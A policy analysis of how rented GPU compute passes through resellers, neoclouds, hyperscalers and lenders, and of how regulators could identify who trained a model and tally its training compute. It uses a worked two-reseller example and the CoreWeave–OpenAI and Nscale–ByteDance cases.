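# Resellers, subleases and GPU marketplaces: identifying who trained an AI model on rented compute

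## How rented compute passes through several companies

Companies that develop large AI models need a lot of compute, the processing capacity of graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips in data centres, and many rent it. They rent from hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale that mainly rent out GPUs. Hyperscalers and neoclouds also rent from each other and resell part of what they rent. A developer may therefore have a contract with a company that owns no chips, and the chips' owner may never have heard of the developer.

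Some AI laws now depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and governments mostly learn this figure from the developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warned that developers have growing incentives to obscure these reports, and proposed that authorities use compute providers, the companies that supply the processing capacity, as a second source. Cross-checking a developer's reported training compute against its suppliers' records is fairly simple when one cloud company owns the chips, runs them and bills the developer. When other companies stand in between, someone has to work out which of them knows the trainer, meaning the organisation that decides on the training run and controls the resulting model, regardless of who pays.

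### The layers

A training run can pass through seven layers, beginning with the site. The building owner has the land, the shell and the power connection, and leases halls to tenants. The chip owner has title to the GPUs. The operator runs the machines from day to day, assigning servers to customers, monitoring power draw and network traffic, and replacing failed parts.

The next companies in the chain are involved through contracts. A wholesale tenant leases a large block of capacity, often an entire cluster for several years. A reseller buys or leases compute from another provider and sells access to it under its own contract with the customer. A GPU marketplace matches owners of spare GPUs with renters, often by the hour, and occupies the same place in the chain as a reseller. The tenant of record is the party that a provider's contract and billing system name as the customer. Each seller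 has its own, so one GPU-hour (one GPU rented for one hour, the usual billing unit) may have three tenants of record at once. When this report treats the tenant of record as a layer, it means the last seller's customer. That customer may be the trainer, a subsidiary, an investor who pays for the compute, or a university.

The word "reseller" causes confusion because it also refers to companies that sell the chips themselves. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells some GPUs directly and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors who supply a scattered network of smaller firms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces this hardware trade. These resellers' paperwork can show who bought a chip and where it was meant to go, but not who used the chip in a given month, because the paperwork covers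 the sale of the hardware and not any later rental of compute.

US regulators have run into the same division of roles. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls on chips, split a licensing programme for data centres in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it did so because one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the computing equipment, run its digital security or have access to the compute. BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, but these arrangements are still common.

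One company can fill several layers. When Google trains a model on its own chips in buildings it runs, almost the whole chain lies inside one firm. Microsoft leases capacity from neoclouds, so it can be a wholesale tenant in one data centre and the chip owner in another. A short chain makes the trainer easy to name but removes the independent record. Heim and colleagues noted that a developer and provider that are the same firm, or close partners, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They would therefore treat a company's internal use of its own chips as compute provision, so that it can't escape the rules by claiming to have no customer.

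### What a cross-check needs

A cross-check needs the trainer's identity, the GPU-hours and chip type, the dates, and some evidence that the work was training. It also needs an identifier that links the companies' records, because the other items are useless if the authority cannot tell which entries describe the same rental.

Providers already collect most of this information for their own purposes. Heim and colleagues used privacy policies, public documents and interviews to list what a provider holds about a direct customer. The list covers names, payment details, internet addresses, the hardware ordered, the hours of use, and technical measurements such as power consumption and traffic between servers. Providers normally can't access a customer's code or training data. In a longer chain, different companies hold different parts of these records.

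| Layer | Trainer's identity | GPU-hours and chip type | Dates | Evidence of training | Identifier for joining records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | No, only its leaseholder | No | Lease term | Power draw of the site at most | Lease number |
| Chip owner | Only if it rents to the trainer directly | Chip type, plus hours sold wholesale | Contract dates | None, unless it is also the operator | Serial numbers, wholesale order numbers |
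| Operator | Seldom; sees accounts and server assignments | Yes, measured | Yes, to the second or hour | Power, network traffic, sometimes chip activity | Server and cluster numbers |
| Wholesale tenant | Only if its customer is the trainer | Hours leased and hours resold | Yes | Only if it manages the machines | Order numbers from its supplier and for its customers |
| Reseller or marketplace | Its direct customer | Hours billed | Yes | Seldom | Order numbers from its supplier and for its customers |
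| Tenant of record | Usually | Invoices | Yes | Knows why it bought the compute | Its customer number |
| Trainer | Yes | Yes, across all suppliers | Yes | Code, data and logs | Account numbers with each supplier |

Only the trainer's row is complete, and the trainer is the company whose claims are in question. The information in the other rows varies in reliability. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of the identity information they give but would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing record of hardware and hours. An authority can therefore expect a reliable figure for how much compute a customer used, but the customer's name may be false. The wholesale tenant and the reseller buy under one order number and sell under another, so their records may be the only ones that connect the two. If a reseller closes down or loses its files, the chip owner still knows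 the hours and the trainer still knows its own run, but no outsider can connect them.

The strength of the evidence of training depends on the kind of rental. Some operators place a layer of software called a hypervisor between the customer and the server, which lets them measure activity on the machine. Others rent out "bare metal", where the customer is responsible for all the software and the operator keeps control of the network. Whether power and network readings can distinguish training from other work is a technical question tied to proposals to make providers classify workloads.

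Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observed that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Avellar and Grunewald calculate the operations by multiplying a chip's peak speed in operations per second by the share of that peak it achieved, the number of seconds it was active, and the number of chips. A provider that cannot measure the achieved share has to assume one or estimate it from power consumption. Eighty million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPU come to about 8.5×10^25 operations at 30% of peak and about 1.1×10^26 at 40%, so the share used can determine whether the same bill falls above or below a 10^26 threshold.

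A developer and its compute provider can also report different numbers of operations for the same training run without either being wrong. Chips often repeat calculations during training because redoing the work takes less memory than storing the result. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish the unique operations a model needs from the larger number the hardware performs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a data-centre operator who declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips carried out 1.5×10^25. An auditor who did not know about the repeated calculations could mistake an honest report for a false one. Both sides can avoid the problem by counting active chip-hours, one of the options Baker and colleagues list. A developer's report should therefore state GPU-hours by chip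 type and supplier as well as total operations.

Even when the hours match perfectly, a customer's total is only an upper limit for any single run because, as Heim and colleagues note, the same GPUs may also have served experiments, smaller models or finished products. The useful figure is what remains after subtracting everything the developer has declared and shown. If that is too small for another large run, it is reassuring.

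### One run, two resellers

These records have to add up correctly because some legal duties depend on how much compute was used to train a model. California's frontier-AI law and New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on the company that provides it.

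A hypothetical developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations on H100s. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 35% of that peak, it completes about 1.25×10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 80 million GPU-hours, or roughly 37,000 GPUs working for 90 days. Neither reseller the developer approaches has that many available, so it rents 60% of the hours from reseller A and 40% from reseller B. None of the companies is trying to hide anything. Both resellers buy from the same chip owner, and the GPUs are in the same data centre.

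If every company reports its customers' use, the authority receives four lines.

| Company reporting | Customer in its records | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Reseller A | 48 million | 6×10^25 |
| Chip owner | Reseller B | 32 million | 4×10^25 |
| Reseller A | The developer | 48 million | 6×10^25 |
| Reseller B | The developer | 32 million | 4×10^25 |

Read line by line, the reports show no run above the threshold of 10^26 operations, because the largest customer record is 6×10^25. This undercounts the run at both levels, since the chip owner's two customer records and the resellers' two are all below the threshold. Adding all four lines overcounts it, giving 2×10^26 operations, because each GPU-hour appears once in the chip owner's records and again in a reseller's. A wholesale tenant between the chip owner and the resellers would add a third copy and raise the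 sum to 3×10^26. Double counting can also make a run below the threshold appear reportable. If a developer bought compute for a run of 6×10^25 through a single reseller, the two reports together would total 1.2×10^26.

An ordinary audit might catch neither mistake. Avellar and Grunewald propose that a cloud provider link usage to each customer's unique identifier, sum the jobs per customer, and compare the total with the hours it billed. In the invented case, the chip owner's sums would match its bills to the hour, but they would be totals for A and B, not for the developer. Avellar and Grunewald recognize that a customer could spread work over several providers, and say that audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Such a platform would help here if A and B entered the developer under the same identifier. But if A's contract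 is with the developer's US subsidiary and B's is with a holding company in Ireland, the platform would show two unrelated customers.

An identifier for the trainer corrects both errors if it is the same in every company's record, including the chip owner's. It could be the company registration number, which Avellar and Grunewald already include among the things exporters should collect about high-risk buyers, as long as affiliates all report the number of one agreed parent. The chip owner's two lines would then both identify the developer, and together they make 10^26. The resellers' lines would also identify the developer and also come to 80 million hours, so the authority could treat them as confirmation of the chip owner's figure and leave them out of the sum. The authority should add up only the chip owners' figures, since a GPU has one owner at a time however many companies rent it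 out.

A trainer field reveals resellers' customers to the chip owner. To avoid this, each reseller could report the chip owner's order number alongside its own customer's identifier, and the authority could match these reports with the chip owner's. This works only if every intermediary files, because a single missing report leaves a block of hours with no trainer attached.

Heim and colleagues doubted that deliberately splitting a run this way would be practical. They argued that each new generation of models needs about ten times the training compute of the last, so if the threshold were set just above today's models, an evader would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and few providers have large enough clusters. This argument is a good one for companies that own their clusters but weaker for resellers, who need only a contract. One chip owner with 370,000 H100s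 could supply a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days through eleven resellers, none of whose records would reach 10^26. Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. That would expose a developer who used all 37,000 GPUs through reseller A for 54 days and then through reseller B for 36, because each reseller would see a rate high enough for a reportable run. It would do little if the developer used both resellers at the same time, because each would see only part of the rate.

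The operator may have a better clue, because heavy traffic between servers suggests that they are working on the same job, even when nobody can say what the job is. If the GPUs allotted to A's customer constantly exchange data with those allotted to B's customer, the operator has reason to suspect that one trainer is behind both accounts. The operator doesn't have this clue if the two halves of the work run in different data centres under different operators.

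Under the European threshold of 10^25 operations, either of the two customer records in the same four lines would be enough to flag the run, and only the double counting would remain. Smaller runs could still be undercounted. For example, if a developer bought 3×10^25 operations in four equal parts, each part would fall below the threshold.

### Three kinds of duty

Someone must have a duty to collect the trainer's identifier and pass it on. A flow-down duty requires a provider to impose the same duties on its resellers by contract. A look-through duty requires a provider to find out who is behind its direct customer. A traceback duty requires each company to name the next one in the chain when an authority asks.

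A flow-down duty would oblige A and B to identify the developer, just as the chip owner identifies them. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Under a flow-down duty, the company that deals with the customer records the name, which it can obtain most easily. But if the duty passed on is to report training runs above 10^26 operations, A and B would each compare only its own hours with the threshold and correctly conclude that it has nothing to file.

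Under a look-through duty, the chip owner could do the sum itself. BIS moved in this direction in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to chips. The headline of National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) described chip sellers as having to know their customer's customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers access through an intermediary and takes into account a customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. Export law already contained a milder obligation for hardware. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a chip seller is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knows the buyer intends to divert the goods, but it must inquire if there are warning signs and may not avoid information to protect itself. Resellers have a commercial reason to dislike look-through,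 because their customer list goes to a supplier who could approach those customers directly.

With traceback, each company keeps its customers' names until an authority asks for them. In the invented case, a regulator who asked the chip owner about the 80 million hours would learn of A and B, which would then identify the developer. But the regulator would need a reason to ask, and the largest entry in the chip owner's records is 6×10^25 operations for a reseller.

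## Wholesale leases between large clouds, neoclouds and AI labs

Real chains like the invented one with two resellers connect some of the best-known companies in the industry, and they can form without anyone hiding anything. CoreWeave, a neocloud based in New Jersey, rents GPUs to AI labs and also to hyperscalers that compete with it for the labs' business. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents from CoreWeave directly and also buys computing capacity from Microsoft and Google, which both rent from CoreWeave. Because CoreWeave is a listed company, it publishes its largest customers' share of its revenue and the text of some contracts, which outsiders can compare with press reports.

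Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds because they are short of capacity, but credit matters too. CoreWeave pays for most of its expansion with loans backed by "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice on such deals, report in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that lenders want a long-term commitment or a guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating. By their figures, CoreWeave paid about 5.9% on part of a loan supported by Meta's commitment, while its unsecured five-year bonds yield about 10%. A hyperscaler may thus be in the chain partly because its credit makes the chips cheaper to finance, and it need not be the company that uses them.

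### OpenAI's direct contract with CoreWeave

OpenAI signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March 2025. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported a second agreement in May. In September, OpenAI ordered up to $6.5 billion more, and CoreWeave put the total at up to about $22.4 billion.

These leases put no company between the chip owner and the lab, so they best show what a neocloud can know about a lab. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, the framework contract under which OpenAI places orders, names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI warrants that it has identified itself accurately, and it may not sublet the capacity without CoreWeave's consent. OpenAI's affiliates can also place orders, so an order form may carry a different name. The two companies also have more than one framework contract. CoreWeave's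 annual report dates one to May 2025, and its loan documents cite another dated March 7, 2025. Even in the simplest case, an authority has to gather several sets of orders, possibly under different names.

The contract covers bare metal, so CoreWeave is responsible for the servers and OpenAI for everything that runs on them. CoreWeave may collect statistics only on its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, and these must not be detailed enough to expose OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave can therefore record how many GPUs OpenAI had, on which dates, and roughly how busy they were. Whether it may log the detailed chip activity that would help distinguish training a model from running a finished one is much less clear. The limit is contractual rather than technical, since CoreWeave's monitoring software gives customers a live view of GPU, network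 and storage behaviour and keeps an audit history.

A regulator that asked CoreWeave for OpenAI's hours without legal backing would probably get nothing. Both companies must keep the orders confidential, and CoreWeave may disclose confidential information without OpenAI's consent only when a court, a competent government body or a law requires it. Even then, it must normally try to warn OpenAI first so that OpenAI can object. Using CoreWeave's records as a cross-check therefore requires a legal duty to disclose them. The records also aren't fully independent, because OpenAI took a $350 million stake in CoreWeave in March 2025, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025). That makes the two companies the kind of close partners that Heim and colleagues worried about. The stake is small compared with the contracts, but an authority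 should know about it.

### Capacity that Microsoft rents

Microsoft is a far larger customer of CoreWeave than OpenAI is. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, or about $1.2 billion, and one unnamed customer for 15%. In 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's $5.1 billion revenue, or roughly $3.4 billion, and no other customer reached 10%. OpenAI's direct payments in 2025 must therefore have been less than about $510 million, although it had committed more than forty times as much for later years.

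CoreWeave's filings do not show whether much of the capacity Microsoft rented served OpenAI. People often assume it did, which is reasonable because Microsoft has been OpenAI's main backer and one of its chief cloud suppliers, and OpenAI needed more GPUs than any one company could easily provide. But the annual report gives Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue without naming any of Microsoft's customers, and that share would be the same if Microsoft had used the GPUs for its own products or rented them to other cloud customers. Weinberg and Gardizy reported in *Microsoft Is a CoreWeave Rival. It’s Also a Big Customer* that Microsoft planned to spend about $10 billion, but that figure doesn't show who used the GPUs either.

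If OpenAI did use these GPUs, Microsoft signed the contract with OpenAI and billed it, while CoreWeave billed Microsoft. CoreWeave would have kept the hardware running, and Microsoft would probably have controlled the software and decided whose work ran on which server. According to the researcher Lockwood's notes on CoreWeave, the company typically rents out whole clusters for about four years at a time. Its billing record for such a cluster might be a single line naming Microsoft, which would stay the same if Microsoft moved OpenAI onto the cluster one month and off it the next. To attribute the hours, an authority would need Microsoft's log of which customer had which servers on which days, tied to CoreWeave's order number.

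CoreWeave's customer list is becoming more informative as labs and other AI developers sign contracts directly. In its 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave calculated that Microsoft's share of its committed future revenue would fall below half once OpenAI's contract was included. By the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of its signed backlog, compared with 85% for the largest customer at the start of the year. Meta, which trains its own models, had by then committed to spend up to about $14.2 billion.

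### Google between CoreWeave and OpenAI

In June 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that CoreWeave would supply computing capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would sell it to OpenAI along with some of Google's own capacity. All three companies declined to comment. Shortly before, Reuters' *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry* had reported the underlying deal between Google and OpenAI, which one source said the companies had finalized in May.

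Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025) reported that OpenAI added Google Cloud to the list of suppliers on its website in July. Curry's *AI Demand Pushes Neoclouds into the Channel Conversation* (2026) reports that CoreWeave has confirmed Google is a customer. But the claim that OpenAI uses the GPUs Google rents from CoreWeave still rests on the unnamed sources. Reuters gave no size for the lease. CoreWeave's annual report limits how large it could have been in 2025, because it implies that Google also accounted for less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue.

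In this chain, Google signs with OpenAI and bills it, and CoreWeave bills Google. CoreWeave presumably runs the machines, as it does for its other customers, but Reuters did not report how the companies divided that work. Because Google sells OpenAI access to both CoreWeave's GPUs and its own chips, OpenAI may not know which of its jobs ran on which. If OpenAI reported its training compute by supplier, it would list both under Google, and only Google could identify the hours that should match CoreWeave's records.

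Those hours may not belong in a training total. Reuters described the purpose as meeting demand for services like ChatGPT, which suggests the capacity was meant to run finished models for users. CoreWeave also advertises that customers can switch capacity between training and serving users.

| Route to OpenAI | Who signs with OpenAI and bills it | Who runs the machines | What CoreWeave can tell about the user | What the evidence is |
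|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | CoreWeave | CoreWeave maintains the hardware, OpenAI controls the software | OpenAI's name, GPUs, dates, rough utilization | Published contract and company filings |
| Through Microsoft | Microsoft | CoreWeave maintains the hardware, Microsoft probably controls the software | That Microsoft rents the GPUs | Filings for Microsoft's rental; inference for OpenAI's use |
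| Through Google | Google | Probably CoreWeave, division with Google unknown | That Google rents the GPUs | Confirmation of each contract; unnamed sources for the link between them |

OpenAI's work could thus appear in CoreWeave's billing system under three customer names, only one of them OpenAI's. CoreWeave's managers may well know more about who uses its GPUs than the billing records show. In the letter that opens the annual report, chief executive Michael Intrator claims that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave's cloud. He doesn't name them or explain whether he counts labs that reach CoreWeave through a hyperscaler. A sales team's knowledge of its customers' customers is useful to an investigator, but nobody can use it to total the GPU-hours a lab used over a year.

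The hyperscaler is the tenant in the leases between large clouds and neoclouds described so far. Curry adds another, a five-year deal that Microsoft signed with the neocloud IREN in November 2025. A neocloud could in principle rent from a hyperscaler and resell the capacity, but none of these deals is a confirmed example. In such a lease, the hyperscaler would be in CoreWeave's position in the table, with good records of the machines and the neocloud listed as its customer.

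AI labs also rent compute from each other. Curry reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bought all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. Although the chain is short and the two companies know each other, an estimate of each lab's compute based on the data centres it owns would credit xAI with GPU-hours that Anthropic was using.

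### Dealers who sell neocloud capacity

Neoclouds also sell through the IT dealers that have long supplied companies with servers and software. CRN's *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* describes such sales at World Wide Technology, a large American dealer. Chris Campbell, who runs its GPU rental business, gave the example of a customer renting 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips for a year at $5 per chip per hour. The rental comes to about $44 million, and a 5% cut would earn the dealer about $2.2 million. Campbell said customers typically want 300 to 1,000 GPUs, and sometimes more.

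These numbers are small beside CoreWeave's contracts, but they matter for reporting thresholds. A thousand GPUs running for a year provide 8.76 million GPU-hours. Even if the B300 were no faster than the older H100, that would come to about 1.1×10^25 operations at 35% of peak. A customer who spent the whole year on one model would then slightly exceed the European threshold. Few customers would do that, but a dealer's ordinary sale is large enough to make it possible.

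What the dealer knows depends on whether it earns a commission or resells. If it earns a commission, the neocloud signs and bills the customer, and the dealer only introduces them. If it resells, the dealer becomes the neocloud's tenant of record, and only the dealer has the customer's name and invoices. Campbell's 5% sounds like a commission, but CRN does not report who signs the contract or sends the bill. Other arrangements in the article look more like resale. The neocloud Nebius has an agreement with the distributor TD Synnex, whose dealers can offer Nebius's GPUs to their own clients, so both a distributor and a dealer may stand between Nebius and the user. Nebius's head of partnerships, Laurelle Roseman, said that even AI companies now want to buy this way. Vultr, another GPU cloud company, would like to sell everything through partners, with consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte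 reselling its services. If it succeeded, and the partners signed the contracts, Vultr might have no record of who trained a model on its GPUs.

### Nvidia as guarantor and possible tenant

Nvidia enters the chain for a different reason, which is to help neoclouds borrow money and buy its chips. In an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, Nvidia agreed to buy, until April 13, 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to other customers, as Varghese reported for Reuters.

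Nvidia has since extended similar guarantees to other neoclouds. According to Nishball and colleagues, these usually run for six years, with a minimum hourly price for each year. If the neocloud finds customers at a higher price, it shares part of the excess with Nvidia. In their worked example, the neocloud charges $6.75 per GPU-hour in the first year and the guaranteed price is $3.68, so Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the neocloud cannot find enough customers, it can require Nvidia to rent the GPUs at the guaranteed price. Neither side wants that, because the neocloud would roughly break even or lose a little money over the life of the project.

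Nvidia rents nothing until a neocloud calls on the guarantee. It may still learn something about the rentals, since it needs hours and prices to calculate its share, but it doesn't need the customers' names. Once a neocloud calls on the guarantee, Nvidia becomes the tenant of record for the unsold GPUs. If Nvidia used them for its own research, which Nishball and colleagues regard as substantial, it could be the trainer. If it passed the capacity on, it would be another intermediary, and the neocloud would know only Nvidia, not the actual user. Nvidia has also started to guarantee data centre leases, which could put its name in a building owner's records.

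For now the case is mostly hypothetical, at least at CoreWeave. Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that Intrator had called the company's near-term capacity "effectively sold out", which leaves little for Nvidia to buy. The guarantees may affect attribution more by changing who neoclouds rent to. Nishball and colleagues think they let neoclouds rent to many smaller companies, often for less than a year, where lenders used to insist on a single hyperscaler for five years. A neocloud with many smaller customers would know more of its users directly. It would also have many more small accounts to watch, and a trainer who wanted to split a run among several sellers could find them more easily.

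### Which company is "the cloud provider"?

Suppose a rule required "the cloud provider" to report any customer that used more than 10^26 operations. In the chain through Google, if "provider" means the company that owns and runs the chips, CoreWeave reports Google as the heavy user, although another company's models ran on the GPUs. If it means the company that sells compute to the lab, Google reports OpenAI but may have to rely on CoreWeave for measurements of how the chips ran. If the rule covers both companies and does not link their reports, the authority receives the same hours twice, as in the two-reseller example.

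It could also receive nothing. CoreWeave could reasonably argue that OpenAI was not its customer for those GPUs, and Google that it was not the provider because the machines belonged to someone else. A dealer in the chain could say that it only arranged the sale. If Nvidia had taken up unsold capacity and passed it on, it could say that it was a tenant itself.

A more specific question can also get a misleading answer. If asked how much compute its customer OpenAI had used, CoreWeave could accurately report OpenAI's direct orders but leave out what OpenAI had used through Microsoft and Google on GPUs in CoreWeave's own data centres. Companies also have an incentive to count generously when they talk to investors, so Intrator's nine out of ten model providers may include labs that a compliance department would count as another company's customers.

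Companies already specify in their contracts who counts as a customer or user. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* include a separate provision on what "Customer" means when CoreWeave has authorized a partner to resell its cloud. The definitions in CoreWeave's contract with Meta cover data that Meta's end users upload, so the contract allows for users beyond the company that signed it. A reporting rule can be just as specific if it assigns duties by function. The company that runs the machines would report the hours, the company that signs with the lab would name the lab, and the shared order number would link the two reports. Google would have to separate the hours it sold OpenAI on CoreWeave's GPUs from those on its own, even if OpenAI's bill shows a single total.

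## Nscale, its lender and a ByteDance subsidiary in Norway

The chain of companies behind a GPU cluster at Glomfjord, in northern Norway, is much shorter than the one from CoreWeave through Google to OpenAI. Nscale, a British neocloud, buys the chips, runs them and bills its customer, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. That name meant little to outsiders until September 2026, when the Financial Times identified the company as a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring rents 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which US export controls keep out of China.

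### Where the name appeared

Nscale filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on September 18, 2026, ahead of a planned share listing in New York. According to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026), Nscale reported revenue of $33.0 million for 2025 in the prospectus and warned that a few customers provide a substantial part of it, but did not name the largest. This omission is ordinary, since US accounting rules require a company to disclose that one customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer.

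Spring's name appears in an exhibit to an earlier draft of Nscale's registration papers. The exhibit is a $105 million loan agreement, signed on June 12, 2025, and restated on September 22, which Macquarie Bank administers as the lenders' agent. The loan pays for the 2,304 chips. The agreement refers to a cloud services contract between Spring and what Dina calls "an Nscale company", so there may be a subsidiary at each end of the lease. Dina found no mention of ByteDance in either document.

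*Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge* (Seglsten, 2026) summarizes the Financial Times's evidence that Spring belongs to ByteDance. Sources close to Nscale confirmed this, and company documents in Singapore connect Spring with ByteDance employees. Apple's and Google's app stores also list Spring as the developer of two ByteDance products, the AI coding tool Trae and Dola, an AI assistant for markets outside China. None of this is a shareholder record, but the three kinds of evidence agree, and anyone can check the app store listings. The listings also suggest that Spring does real business and is not a shell that ByteDance set up for the lease.

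The newspaper put Spring's share of Nscale's 2025 revenue at 73%, or about $24 million according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The prospectus showed that Nscale depended heavily on one customer, but the customer's name came out through the loan agreement, which Nscale had to file because US securities rules require companies that sell shares to the public to file their important contracts. If Nscale had stayed private, the agreement would probably not have become public.

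ByteDance's connection with Nscale was partly public. In April 2025, *AI startup Nscale chases ByteDance deal and US$1.8 billion in debt* (Arroyo and Ford, Bloomberg) described a document that Nscale was showing to potential lenders and investors. In it, Nscale said it was finalizing a contract with ByteDance worth up to $2 billion and offering ByteDance 27,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in Norway. According to the document, a smaller ByteDance project had begun operating earlier that year. A ByteDance spokesperson acknowledged discussions about expanding the business but said the $2 billion figure "significantly overstates the scale of any possible cooperation". Nscale said it did not comment on speculation.

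Nscale used ByteDance's name when it wanted to borrow but left it out when it offered shares. The spokesperson's caution seems justified, since Spring's contract covers less than a tenth of the chips in the offer. An estimate of ByteDance's compute based on the offering document would have been wrong by a factor of almost twelve.

### What Macquarie required

Macquarie, like CoreWeave's lenders, depended on the customer's payments. Spring committed to renting the chips in May 2025, and that commitment helped support the loan a month later, when Nscale was about a year old and had little else to offer a lender. If the US government had stopped the service, Nscale would have lost most of its revenue while still owing money on the chips.

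Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Macquarie therefore required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls. Nscale also had an outside firm carry out due diligence on Spring and its parent to make sure the deal was legal. This seems slightly at odds with Dina's finding that the loan agreement doesn't mention ByteDance. Both can be right if the agreement refers to Spring's parent without naming it, or if the Financial Times learned about the due diligence from its sources.

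US export controls at the time restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but Spring bought none. Arroyo and Ford described renting from non-Chinese companies as an established way round the rules that already worried officials in Washington. The Financial Times called the Norwegian arrangement lawful, and Seglsten, Dina and Tom's Hardware all repeat that judgment. According to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*, it helped that Nscale is British, because British providers had historically faced looser export rules than American ones. A US rule of November 2026 may now require a licence for such a service, even one already running.

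The closest public duty to Macquarie's conditions was the chip seller's duty to investigate signs of diversion. That duty concerned where the hardware would end up, and these chips stayed in Norway with the company that bought them. The reports on the case mention no public rule that required Nscale to find out who owned Spring, monitor what Spring did with the chips, or report on it to a government. Macquarie required the monitoring and the reports, though the reports went to a bank rather than a government, and Nscale had an outside firm investigate Spring and its parent.

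Together, the bank's conditions and the due diligence come close to what a look-through duty would require, and they show that a neocloud can do this work and still close the deal. This is some evidence against an objection providers might raise, that customers would refuse such scrutiny. But ByteDance had an unusually strong reason to accept it, since it could not buy the chips for use in China, and a customer with more choice might have gone elsewhere.

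A lender's conditions are also weaker than a legal duty, because a bank can waive them or decide that a suspicious report does not justify calling in the loan. Macquarie had a reason to be lenient, since cutting off Spring would have removed the income that was repaying the debt. It also had no evident obligation to pass what it learned to an authority.

### The records in a cross-check

An authority that wanted to compare ByteDance's account of its training compute with Nscale's records for 2025 would have found the relevant information in several places.

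| Record | Who holds it | Tenant and parent | Amount of compute | Evidence of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Public | Neither | None, only revenue | None |
| Loan agreement | Public since the filing | Spring, with ByteDance not named | 2,304 B200 chips, but no hours | None |
| Company documents and app stores | Public | Spring and its links to ByteDance | None | None |
| Due diligence on Spring | Nscale, and presumably Macquarie | Both | None | Unlikely |
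| Anomaly reports, if there were any | Nscale and Macquarie | Spring | Only for the events reported | Only if training counted as an anomaly |
| Nscale's billing and operating logs | Nscale | Spring | GPU-hours by date | Power and network readings, if Nscale kept them |

Nscale knew whom it was dealing with, and the due diligence should contain better proof of ownership than the newspaper could assemble. Matching Nscale's records to ByteDance's would be harder than identifying the tenant. If ByteDance reported its training runs under its own name and Nscale reported a tenant called Spring, an automated comparison of the two lists would find no match. The authority would need the ultimate parent's identifier on both lists, and would need to know whether other ByteDance companies rented from Nscale. ByteDance also uses an Nscale data centre in Iceland, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed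 Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, but nothing public shows which company signed for it. The tenant for the smaller project of early 2025 is also unknown.

ByteDance's ownership of Spring does not identify the trainer either. Spring develops applications and may have used the chips for its own products, or it may equally have signed the lease for a research team elsewhere in the group. In the second case, Spring would be the tenant of record but another ByteDance company would be the trainer. Only ByteDance's internal records would show which company used the chips.

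The number of chips limits how much computation the cluster could do. A B200 performs roughly 2.3×10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, a little over twice as many as an H100. At 35% of peak, the whole cluster would complete about 6.7×10^21 operations an hour, so it would take about two months to pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about 20 months to reach 10^26. Seglsten gives a much higher speed for the B200, up to 20 petaflops (2×10^16 operations a second), but that applies to a coarser number format that developers use mainly to run finished models. A regulator who used it to estimate training compute would overstate the total almost ninefold.

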